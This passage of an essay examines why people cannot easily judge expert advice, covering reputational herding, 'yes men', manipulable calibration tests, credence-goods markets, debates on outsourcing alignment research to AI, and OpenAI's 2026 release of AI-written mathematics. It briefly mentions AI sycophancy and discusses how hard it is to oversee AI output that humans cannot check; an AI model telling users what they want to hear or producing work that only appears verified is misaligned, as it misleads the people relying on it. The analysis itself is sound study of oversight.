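0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63 per cent.

He is more likely to be proved right if he says "cable", and this helps his reputation. Suppose the 70 per cent is an average over strong technicians, whose tests are right 80 per cent of the time, and weak ones, whose tests are right 60 per cent of the time. The two are equally common, and he does not know which he is. If the owner assumes he is reporting his test result, she will put the chance that he is strong at 57 per cent when he proves right and 33 per cent when he proves wrong. He can expect her estimate to average 48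 per cent if he says "cable" and 42 per cent if he says "router". Both averages are below 50 per cent because a surprising test result suggests a weak technician.

He will therefore say "cable" whatever the test shows. An owner who understands this learns nothing from his answer, and her belief stays at 80 per cent. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, in this two-signal version of the model, honest reporting is possible only if the prior probability lies between (1 − *t*)/2 and (1 + *t*)/2, where (1 + *t*)/2 is the signal's average accuracy. At 70 per cent accuracy, *t* is 0.4, so the prior must lie between 30 and 70 per cent.

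The technician has not exactly lied, since the cable really is the best single guess, but the owner never learns the test result. For a 10-euro cable this hardly matters, because she would try the cable first anyway. It matters more if A means "your records are safe" and B means "they are exposed". An honest report of the test would have raised her estimate of the chance of exposure from 20 to 37 per cent, which might justify paying for an inspection. The owner also cannot combine results she never hears. If two technicians ran independent tests and both pointed to B, B would be the likelier answer, at 58 per cent, yet she would hear "A" twice. Competition between experts does not help in the model. As long as their signals are independent given the truth and their rewards keep the same form, each expert has the same incentives as he would have alone.

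The conclusion is more pessimistic when signals vary continuously, like a reading on a dial. If such a signal carries any information about ability, full honesty is impossible for almost every prior belief and almost every way of valuing reputation. An earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), found that an expert can still credibly convey the direction of what he knows but not its strength. He can tell the owner that her risk is above average, for example, but cannot convince her that it is extreme. Because his reports are less precise, evaluators also learn about his ability more slowly.

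The theorem has exceptions. Experts still report honestly if all answers are equally likely beforehand, or if a signal is either perfect or pure noise. Contracts that pay for particular reports can also restore honesty. The bias is not always towards the expected answer. An expert who knows his own ability, and whose listeners expect his overall opinion rather than his raw signal, will exaggerate, because able experts tend to hold more extreme views. The whole argument also assumes that the evaluator learns the truth before judging the expert, which may never happen with the records.

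*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, provides some laboratory support for the theory. Participants reported on an uncertain fact to evaluators, who then compared the report with the truth. Reporters were more honest when the fact was more uncertain beforehand, as the theory predicts, but standard theory does not explain some of the other behaviour in the experiment.

### Yes men

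The technician above leans towards what everyone thinks likely. A different distortion arises when the person judging the advice has nothing better to compare it with than her own opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, analyses firms in which supervisors assess their workers subjectively. Firms need such assessments to get workers to make an effort, but the assessments also give workers a reason to report what they think the supervisor believes.

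Suppose a fault has two equally likely causes. The owner's hunch is right 60 per cent of the time, and a careful test is right 90 per cent of the time. She cannot measure the technician's diligence, so she pays him a bonus if his finding agrees with her hunch. This gives him some incentive to test carefully, as long as he doesn't know her hunch. If he tests carefully, he agrees with her with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, compared with 0.5 if he guesses. Once she mentions her hunch, he can earn the bonus every time by agreeing with her, without doing the test.

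Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort from its workers to keep them honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that the firm has to choose. They show that an optimally designed contract can make the worker both exert effort and tell the truth. Few people who call a technician will design such a contract, but the shop owner can protect herself more easily by keeping her hunch to herself until she has heard the diagnosis. AI systems can show a similar tendency to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

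### Whether clients reward agreement

Both theories depend on the client behaving in a certain way. In the reputational theory, she must take an answer she expected as a sign of competence and become more willing to consult that adviser again. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, tested this on 307 participants in Toulouse, most of them students.

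Each participant guessed the colour of a ball that a computer had drawn from a jar of ten. Depending on the session, six or seven of the balls were green and the rest blue. Participants got advice from a robot that was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time). The first piece of advice was free. For a second draw, they could buy advice from the same robot for 5 points, and a correct guess was worth 500. They did not learn whether the first advice had been right until they had made both guesses, so they could judge the robot only by whether it had named the more likely colour.

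When seven of the ten balls are green, a perfect robot says "green" 70 per cent of the time and a defective one 50 per cent. Hearing "green" should therefore raise the probability that the robot is perfect from 50 to 58 per cent, and hearing "blue" should lower it to 38 per cent. After "blue", the robot's next answer has a 69 per cent chance of being right, slightly below the 70 per cent from always guessing green, so a rational participant would stop paying for the robot's advice.

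Participants bought further advice just as often when the first advice was "blue" as when it was "green", in treatments with one robot and with two, and with either jar. About half did not change their opinion of the robot at all. Between 22 and 34 per cent, depending on the treatment, either always bought advice or never did. Many of the others repeated their last decision if their last guess had been right, even though each round brought new robots and the earlier result was no guide to them. Participants did use the advice when guessing, so they learned about the ball from it but concluded almost nothing about the robot.

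This counts against the theory's assumption that agreeing with common opinion wins an adviser more business. It does not show that advisers are honest, because the advisers were machines with nothing to gain. It also does not show that people cannot judge advisers, because Bregolin and colleagues did not pay participants for accurate opinions of the robots. They point out that evaluators in the experiment by Meloso and colleagues, who were paid for accuracy and also saw the truth, formed opinions that were ordered roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Participants also had no pride at stake in the colour of a ball. Bregolin and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Schoar and Sun (2024) in which people rated financial advice significantly higher when it matched what they already believed about investing. An adviser may therefore still gain by agreeing with the client, even if agreeing with the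 statistics brings little benefit.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

An adviser who states probabilities appears to offer a way round these problems. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if, in the long run, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, about 20 per cent of the days when she gives a 20 per cent chance, and so on. A layperson can check this by counting the days, without knowing any meteorology.

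Unfortunately, a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing any meteorology. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game in which the forecaster picks a method and Nature picks the weather. If her method is a fixed rule, Nature can defeat it, for example by sending rain whenever the rule gives a chance of rain below 50 per cent and sunshine whenever it gives a higher one. But if she can choose at random, for example between two nearby forecasts, Nature cannot make the weather contradict her choice every time. Foster and Vohra prove that she can then bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather.

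The theorem assumes a long series of forecasts and a forecaster who sees the outcomes as she goes along, so it does not guarantee that she will pass over a few dozen days. It shows that passing does not prove knowledge, but not that calibrated forecasters are ignorant, since a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will also pass.

A stricter test may not solve the problem. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) shows that a forecaster who knows which tests she will face can pass all of them at once, even if there are infinitely many, provided they can be put in a numbered list. However, if the tests are all the calibration tests a computer could run, no computer could carry out her method.

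In 2008 the economists Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni extended the problem to a broad class of tests that meet two conditions. The test must be very likely to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities, whatever those are. Any decision to reject a forecaster must also depend only on outcomes and forecasts up to that date, not on what she would predict for later dates. For any such test, an ignorant forecaster can randomise her forecasts in a way that makes her almost as likely to pass as a real expert. Most practical ways of checking a forecaster meet the second condition. The theorem does not cover tests that require her to hand over a complete theory of the future at the start, and mathematicians have constructed tests of that kind which an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. It also proves only that a winning strategy exists, not that an ordinary charlatan could find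 it.

Comparing two forecasters reveals more about their competence than testing one alone. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster says 50 per cent every day. The other says 90 per cent on some days and 10 per cent on the rest, and she is right about how often it rains on each kind of day. Both are perfectly calibrated. But if the outcome she considers more likely happens on nine of ten days, the probability she gave the whole sequence of outcomes is about 40 times the probability the first forecaster gave it, since (0.9 / 0.5)⁹ × (0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 40.

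Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein based a test on this comparison, also in 2008. They showed that if one of the two forecasters knows the true probabilities, the test will very probably identify her unless her rival's forecasts are nearly the same as hers. That year Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. On the days when one forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of rain and the other gives 50, it cannot rain both 90 and 50 per cent of the time, so at least one of them must fail if such days are frequent enough. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities always passes, and ignorant rivals fail in all but a small set of possible worlds, where "small" has a technical meaning that does not translate into a probability.

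These results assume that one of the candidates is a real expert. If both forecasters are ignorant, one still wins the likelihood comparison but may only be less wrong than the other. Feinberg and Stewart have a variant in which several ignorant forecasters cannot guarantee that they will all pass, but a true expert sometimes fails it. All of these tests also require known outcomes. If a technician says the shop's records have a 95 per cent chance of being safe, the owner may never be able to score that forecast.

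### Markets where some experts diagnose badly

A customer with no record to consult might look at prices, assuming that good experts can charge more. Liu, Rasch and colleagues (2025), in *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services*, examine this by adding weak experts to the standard model of credence goods. An able expert always diagnoses correctly, while a weak one is right with a probability between a half and one. Customers can verify the treatment and notice if it fails, but the expert is not liable, and there is only one expert in the market.

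Weak experts should sometimes ignore their own diagnosis. In the 2011 experiment, a cure was worth 10 points, the two treatments cost 2 and 6, and a problem was equally likely to be minor or major. With these numbers, perfect diagnosis creates an average gain of 6 points per customer. An expert who is right 70 per cent of the time cures 85 per cent of customers at an average cost of 4, for a gain of 4.5. Giving everyone the expensive treatment creates a gain of 4. The two policies are equal at 60 per cent accuracy, and below that the expert does better to treat every problem as major. An honest but weak expert may therefore appear to overtreat customers when she is doing the best she can for them.

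Liu and colleagues find that when customers know an expert's ability, she has a reason to choose the best policy for that ability, because she can charge for the whole gain. When customers don't know, a weak expert can copy any price list an able one posts. In equilibrium the two therefore earn the same, and customers cannot infer competence from profitable prices. The weak expert earns more than she would if customers knew her ability, and the able one earns less. The market may still work efficiently, but weak experts can also end up following diagnoses they should ignore, or able experts can end up wasting their knowledge by giving everyone the same treatment.

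In that last case, making the weak experts slightly better or the able ones more common changes nothing, because nobody is acting on a diagnosis. A large enough improvement, however, guarantees an efficient outcome. Making ability visible, for example through certification, never lowers efficiency in this model and sometimes raises it. Small fines for insufficient treatment also help if a third party can verify that the treatment failed. The basic model treats ability as fixed, which suits an emergency better than a career in which experts can study.

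Experts can often buy better information. *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they would in a laboratory market of 576 students. Some experts received a perfect signal of the customer's problem, and others received a signal that was right 70 per cent of the time. A third group chose how accurate their signal would be, from 50 per cent, which was free, to 100 per cent, which cost 10 units of the experimental currency. A cure was worth 150 units to the customer, and experts paid the customer 50 units if they gave the cheap treatment for a major problem.

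Experts provided the treatment that their diagnostic signal indicated 76.8 per cent of the time when the signal was perfect and 70.4 per cent when it was 70 per cent accurate. The lower figure is hard to attribute to dishonesty, because at that accuracy the experiment was close to the point where giving everyone the expensive treatment is best, and a cautious expert might well do that. The figure also understates the harm, since an expert who always follows a 70 per cent accurate signal still chooses the wrong treatment three times in ten. Customers were less willing to trade when diagnosis was uncertain, and they took home 20.70 euros on average, compared with 23.78 when it was perfect.

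Most experts who could choose their accuracy bought some, but not enough. Perfect diagnosis was worth more to the expert and customer together than it cost, yet experts chose it only 14 per cent of the time. They most often chose 80 per cent accuracy, and in 18 per cent of cases they bought no information (21 per cent when the customer was insured, 16 per cent when not). The penalty for a visible failure gave experts some reason to find out what was wrong, but much of the benefit of a better diagnosis went to the customer, who could not see how much accuracy the expert had bought.

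## Advice with no visible result

A penalty for visible failure does not protect the shop owner when she asks about her customer records. If the technician is wrong, she sees no sign of it, so she never gets the chance to refuse to pay.

### Five ways a result can be missing

Five different obstacles can leave a user without an observable success condition, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others.

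The result may come late. A 25-year-old who asks how much to save for retirement will not learn whether the advice was good for about forty years, and by then the adviser will probably have retired.

Chance may hide the result. Suppose a fund manager really can beat the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, but her yearly lead has a standard deviation of 10 points. After *n* years, the standard error of her average lead is 10/√*n*. A common rule of thumb is to treat a result as more than luck once it is twice its standard error. Her average lead would typically take 100 years to reach that threshold.

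Sometimes nobody can know what would have happened if the user had ignored the advice. A man takes a cholesterol-lowering drug for twenty years and has no heart attack, but he might not have had one anyway. A trial that randomly gives thousands of people either the drug or a dummy pill can show that the drug works on average, but not that it helped him.

Wrong advice may look the same as right advice until it causes harm, and even then no one may notice. For example, a man follows a friend's advice and has only one witness sign his will, in a country where the law requires two. The will looks valid, and he dies without learning that it is void.

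Finally, the user may need expertise to recognise success. A café owner who can't read Japanese but orders a sign in it gets the result at once. She can't judge the sign, though any reader of Japanese could do so in seconds.

The question about the shop's records runs into all five obstacles:

| Obstacle | What would help | The customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Late result | Waiting | A thief may come next week or in ten years |
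| Chance | Many similar cases | Whether a thief finds the exposed folder is partly luck |
| No comparison | Similar shops that got different advice | A year without a theft does not show that the encryption prevented one |
| Silent failure | An inspection or an alarm | A thief copies the records and leaves the originals |
| Expertise | Someone who can read the result | The settings page means nothing to the owner |

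This combination is worse than any one obstacle. Waiting would help if the result were only late, but not if the owner doesn't notice the theft when it happens. An inspection would reveal the failure, but the owner could not tell a good inspection from a bad one.

### A repair that fails after a month

Repairs have some of the same problems to a lesser degree. Suppose the technician gets the router working by restarting it, although its power supply is failing. The owner sees a web page load and pays, but a month later the router stops working again. She wanted a connection that lasts, and a page loading on the first day is only an early sign of that.

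Evidence about whether a router repair was sound builds up slowly. Suppose a sound repair has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any month and a makeshift one has a 30 per cent chance. Both look the same on the first day. A month without trouble favours a sound repair by 0.98 to 0.70, or 1.4 to 1, and six such months favour it by about 7.5 to 1. A failure in the first month favours a makeshift repair by 15 to 1, but the technician can still blame a new fault, and the owner has no way to check.

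The owner can also check parts of the security question herself. If she knows the web address of the backup folder, she can open it on a phone that isn't logged in to anything. If her customer list appears, she can tell without any expertise that the records are exposed. If it doesn't appear, she has ruled out only one of many possible openings. Laypeople can often confirm a single fault when shown it, but they usually can't confirm that a system has no faults.

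### Effort goes where the owner can see it

An adviser who does several jobs for the same user has to divide his time between them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models an agent in this position. The principal can measure some of the agent's tasks better than others, and the more attention the agent gives one task, the harder it is for him to attend to the rest. Paying for the measurable task therefore makes him work harder on it and neglect the others. One of the paper's examples is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

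Suppose the technician spends a day on the shop's network and can divide his time between the connection and the security of the records. On each task, the first four hours are worth 30 euros an hour to the owner, and any further hours are worth 10 euros each. If she pays him a flat fee, he will work eight hours. He gains nothing by favouring one task, so he divides the time as she would want, four hours on each, and his work is worth 240 euros to her.

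Now she adds a bonus that rises with the speed of the connection. He works ten hours instead of eight and spends them all on the connection, where they are worth 4 × 30 + 6 × 10 = 180 euros. The bonus has made him work harder but left her 60 euros worse off, even before she pays it. She will probably think it worked, because she can see the faster connection but not the security work he left undone.

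Leaving aside its cost, the bonus benefits the owner only if the first four hours of security work are worth less than 15 euros each to her. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a flat fee can be the best contract even when one task is easy to measure, which may be why so many real contracts have fewer incentives than simpler theories recommend. They also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. The owner could pay one technician by results to fix the router and another a fixed fee to secure the records.

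This qualifies the case for paying by results. Liability worked well in the laboratory, but the sellers there had only one task. A flat fee removes the technician's incentive to favor the router over the records, but it gives him no reason to care about the records, so it depends on him doing some security work without extra reward.

### Experts who never learn that they were wrong

We have assumed so far that the technician knows how to secure the records and may only lack a reason to do it. But he can't see the result of his work either, and without that feedback he may never have learned to do the job properly.

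The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had reached opposite views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who judged burning buildings correctly at a glance, while much of Kahneman's work was about confident judgements that turned out to be wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they largely agreed. An expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen, and if the expert has had a chance to learn these cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Fire commanders and chess masters meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not. Experts cannot easily tell which group they belong to, because people without real skill can feel just as sure of their judgements.

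Plentiful feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he spread the disease. Many of the patients he picked out fell ill, and each new case strengthened his belief in his intuition.

*Competence in Experts* (1992), by James Shanteau, reviewed research on many professions. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and mathematicians showed real skill. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. Fields with good performance tended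 to have feedback, but also more repetitive tasks and more predictable problems, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback.

The same may be true of the shop's technician. He finds out within minutes whether a router works, so he has probably become good at routers. He gets less feedback on security. In the illustrative figures used earlier, an incompetent technician leaves an opening in 30 per cent of shops, and only one opening in ten comes to light. If he secures 50 shops a year, he leaves openings in 15 of them and hears about one or two. As far as he knows, about 48 of his 50 customers have had no trouble, so he can sincerely tell the next one that his methods work.

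But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and people can learn without feedback from their own customers. A technician might practise on systems that an instructor has deliberately left vulnerable, work from a checklist, or study reports of break-ins elsewhere. Twenty years of securing shops is weak evidence of his competence unless he had some way like these to discover his mistakes.

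### The argument that checking is easier

An optimist could accept all this and still tell the owner not to worry. She can't do the technician's work, but she may be able to check it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. It is usually easier to check an answer than to produce it.
2. The user can therefore check answers that she could not have produced.
3. If an answer fails the check, she can reject it and ask for another, so wrong answers cost her little.
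4. An answer that passes is good enough in every respect that matters to her.
5. So she can safely delegate the work.

The first premise is true of some problems. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the answer is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second, and internet security depends on this difference. On a smaller scale, finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 by hand takes patience, but anyone with a pocket calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is the answer.

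The second premise does not follow from the first, because checking can be easier than finding and still be too hard for the user. Suppose a specialist needs a month to find a flaw in an encryption program and an hour to confirm it once a colleague has pointed it out. Checking is then more than a hundred times faster, but the shop owner still can't do it.

How easily someone can check an answer also depends on what comes with it. For example, it is easy to produce a very large number that is the product of exactly two primes by multiplying two large primes. The recipient can check this property quickly if given the two primes, but can't practically confirm it from the product alone. Similarly, a technician who says only that the records are secure has given the owner an answer without the means to check it.

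### The client who cannot tell

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), rejects the argument even for many everyday purchases. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) argues against the plan to have AI systems solve alignment themselves, but most of its reasons apply to anyone who hires an expert. It begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

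Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic, because the client has at least found a real expert. He expects someone who knows nothing about a subject to be at least as likely to hire an adviser who is equally clueless or happy to hide the problems. He cites a passage from *Great Hackers* (2004), an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. Graham's "design paradox" is that a company cannot make its products beautiful just by hiring a great designer, because managers without taste won't recognise one. Portfolios don't help people who can't judge them. Awards and past jobs don't help much either, in Graham's view, because they depend more on fashion and connections than on ability.

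Wentworth's other main point concerns the third premise. A client can send back bad work only if she notices that it is bad. If she does not, repeating the process will not help. For the same reason, he doubts that anyone can solve the problem by trial and error.

Wentworth attacks the fourth premise in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which contrasts his views with those of the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He believes that if he researched the keyboard, water bottle, carpet or refrigerator in his house in depth, he would usually find a flaw that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to have fixed. Buyers don't notice such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them, which is the same multitask problem as with the technician.

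The household example rests on Wentworth's impression, not on a count of defects. One commenter on the essay reports the opposite experience. The more he learns about popular products, the more clever features he discovers that he would never have thought of. He adds that buyers have little time and only need a purchase to make their lives better, so it doesn't matter much if a long investigation would have found something even better.

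That answer works well for keyboards, because a slightly uncomfortable keyboard still types, but poorly for the customer records, where one exposed backup undoes everything else the technician got right. The same discussion includes a closer parallel, in which a hundred workers build a product that works only if all of them do their part correctly. The product fails at launch, and the man who built one small component can't tell even afterwards whether he did his job properly.

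Graham's paradox also applies only to people who can't recognise good design, and many people can recognise it without being able to produce it. Plenty of drivers who could not design a car can see that one is ugly. But Graham also says that programmers can't identify a great programmer until they have worked with him, and admits that he at first thought a friend he now admires was an idiot. If so, some general expertise isn't enough to pick an adviser, and even a knowledgeable user needs to see the adviser at work.

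### Recognising, policing and learning

A reviewer of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* defends the first premise, arguing that it is easier to understand an idea than to think of it. Otherwise, the reviewer says, someone who had solved a hard problem could persuade others no better than someone with a wrong solution, and open debate would be useless. This argument is persuasive for people who already know the field. But the reviewer concedes that an arbitrary amateur might gain nothing from an arbitrary expert, and the shop owner is such an amateur.

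Jan Leike, who works on the supervision of AI systems, offers a more practical version in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a second AI system points to a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is one. Similarly, the phone test of the backup folder shows that even a layperson can recognize some faults once somebody has pointed them out. But confirming those faults does not show that there are no others. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* explains that writing code can be easier than checking someone else's, because a programmer writing her own code can stick to methods she understands, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever the other programmer chose to do.

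Another reply is that the user doesn't need to check the advice if other experts do. Patients can't evaluate their doctors very well, but they mostly get reasonable treatment, partly because other doctors have some idea of what should work. Much professional work is also standard, so a lawyer who has drawn up a thousand simple wills is unlikely to make a mistake in the next one. This gives the shop owner a reason to prefer widely used software to something written specially for her, because specialists have had more chances to examine it.

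The protection weakens when the job is unusual, and it can fail altogether in a profession that gets no feedback. Doctors in Europe bled their patients for centuries, with the approval of other doctors. Agreement between experts is reassuring only if at least some of them can find out when they are wrong.

Users can also learn, which Wentworth considers the best solution. He expects even incomplete knowledge to help, as long as it doesn't make the client overconfident. In the case of the technician's mistake about the records, an owner who has learned only that encrypting a database does not protect a separate copy will ask where the backups are, and that question might be enough to uncover the exposed folder. Wentworth thinks well-designed tools can help too. In what he calls a parable, pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake because its lever was identical to the one for the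 flaps. The remedy was a little rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. But the designer of such a tool must already know which mistakes people will make.

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that the answer depends on the kind of work. Some tasks have a score, and anyone can see whether it goes up. In ordinary science, researchers can run experiments, and they have a fairly good record of judging one another's results. In conceptual work, people can often check a result only by thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak check. He is therefore most hopeful about delegating work that experiments or formal methods can test. A large release of AI-written mathematics in October 2026 shows how much formal methods help a non-expert.

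### Mathematics papers with and without a machine check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Some of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version.

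The first three premises hold very well for a proof in Lean. The shop owner could install Lean, run it on the file and see whether it reports an error, without knowing any mathematics. She would be relying on Lean, which many mathematicians use and have reason to scrutinise, and hardly at all on the AI model.

A user who checks a proof with the proof-checking program Lean would know only that it establishes the statement in the file, which may not mean what the accompanying paper claims. For instance, it is easy to prove that every even number both larger and smaller than 10 is the sum of two primes, because no such numbers exist. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it had settled Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone has to read the definitions and assumptions, and in research mathematics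 that takes an expert.

A formal check also can't show that a result is new or important. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found solutions that others had already published, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list's website, had marked the problems as open only because he did not know of any solutions. Checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake, since nobody disputed them.

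Readers of the remaining manuscripts are in a weaker position. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing Retraction Watch, that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised 14 more. The error invalidated an argument in one of the three and affected the other two. OpenAI says it found the errors in an internal audit. A completed Lean proof cannot rest on a sign error of this kind. The 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the release, but this figure covers only errors that came to light within a day, so it is a poor guide to the total. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had gone out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

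The first premise may even be false for these papers. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically need months or years to review a major result. An AI system can evidently produce such papers faster than mathematicians can read them, although computer time and human time are not the same and most of the results are not major.

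Even a mathematician may get little from reading the mathematical papers OpenAI published. The mathematician Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who opened one on a problem he had long found interesting. He found the paper so unclear that he would have rejected it at once if a journal had sent it to him, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). Lee asked a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the best-known results. Its reply was that the result was a serious hallucination and that nobody should cite it without a full expert audit. That does not prove the result wrong, and a layperson who did the same would be left with two AI answers that contradict each other.

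The adviser has some control over how much the user can check. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a Lean certificate for each. Users who can't judge a proof can still prefer one that comes with a certificate.

The owner might want a similar certificate for her records, and some programs can prove facts about other software. But in the discussion of Wentworth's household goods, one participant objects that stating exactly what he wants in such a tool's language would take at least as much work as writing the software, and that a good security specialist would still distrust the tool's assumptions. A proof might cover the encryption program but leave out the backup folder because nobody thought to mention it.

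### Research without a formal proof

Most research outside mathematics has no proof that a computer could check. Suppose the owner asks an AI system whether encryption prevents thefts of customer records. The system collects figures on a thousand shops, writes a program to analyse them and delivers a paper concluding that encryption halves the number of thefts. She can confirm that the program runs and produces the numbers in the paper.

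A researcher in the field might reject the paper after noticing that the shops with encryption also had better passwords, which could explain the difference. Carlsmith trusts scientists to make this kind of judgement about one another's work. The owner, who has seen only that the program runs and the numbers match, would have no reason to reject the paper.

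## Judging the adviser instead of the answer

Suppose the shop owner's technician says her customer records are secure because the software encrypts them, and a security consultant says they are exposed. The owner can't tell from the settings page who is right, but she may be able to judge the two people and trust the one who is more likely to be right.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can justifiably choose between experts who disagree if she has to decide before she could become an expert herself. He calls this the *novice/expert problem*. It goes back at least to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

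### Is trust in experts blind?

Goldman was partly answering the philosopher John Hardwig. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He thinks such beliefs can be rational. If he has good reason to think that a mechanic has good reasons, he has good reason to believe what the mechanic tells him. But he thinks this shows only that the mechanic knows what he is talking about, and is not evidence about the car. Hearing of the mechanic's evidence, in his view, does not strengthen the case for rebuilding the carburettor.

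Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson must sometimes refuse to think for himself. He may catch the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions. But he would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that his doctor is incompetent. He can ask other doctors, but then he is relying on them instead. In a later paper Hardwig called this kind of trust blind. Goldman notes that Hardwig first wrote "at least partially blind" and then dropped the qualification.

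Goldman accepts that a layperson usually lacks the expert's reasons, but replies that she can have her own reasons for thinking one expert's reasons are better than another's. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* also disputes Hardwig's claim that the layperson has no evidence, and Bayes' rule seems to support the objection. If the consultant warns owners more often when their records are exposed than when the records are safe, a warning raises the probability that the owner's records are exposed, even if the owner understands none of the reasons for it.

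Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, separates four questions that someone judging an adviser needs to answer: whether he is an expert in the field, whether he is more expert than his rival, whether he believes what he is saying, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. A diploma may help answer the first question without helping to show whether he believes what he says.

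### How the experts argue

The owner could ask both advisers to make their case in front of her. Goldman calls a claim *esoteric* if she has no way to judge it, such as a claim about the strength of an encryption method, and *exoteric* if she can judge it. Most of the important claims will be esoteric, so she can rarely check the argument for a conclusion herself. But she can see how the exchange goes. For example, the technician might say that the software encrypts everything, the consultant might reply that a different program makes the backups, and the technician might have no answer. She might see this happen repeatedly, while the consultant always has an answer.

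Goldman calls this *dialectical superiority* and treats it as an inconclusive sign that the adviser knows more. Someone who can answer every objection has probably thought about the matter before. Goldman gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, which a skilled debater can produce without knowing much.

A debater can also sound convincing without answering an objection. Guerrero observes that a good coach would train an expert to respond confidently to every objection, even those he can't answer, and an audience that can't follow the content would not notice. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts also debate well. The owner therefore learns most when the argument touches on something exoteric, meaning something she can check herself. For example, the technician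 loses a point if he denies that any backup exists and she finds a monthly bill for storing one.

### Agreement and credentials

She could also find out how many other specialists agree with each adviser. Their agreement is evidence if they looked into the matter separately, because each of them had a chance to notice a mistake. It is much weaker evidence if they are repeating what they heard. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and a thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's own word. Goldman also doubts that a layperson should side with creationists if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

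But experts who do their job properly also rely on one another. Levy points out that some scientific papers have thousands of authors, who typically cannot repeat each other's work, and that a biologist may accept the theory of evolution partly on trust. The healthy amount of reliance varies by field. A layperson who thinks that good scientists never defer to anyone may mistake ordinary teamwork for a conspiracy, while one who has never thought about the question may see a consensus where experts are only following one another.

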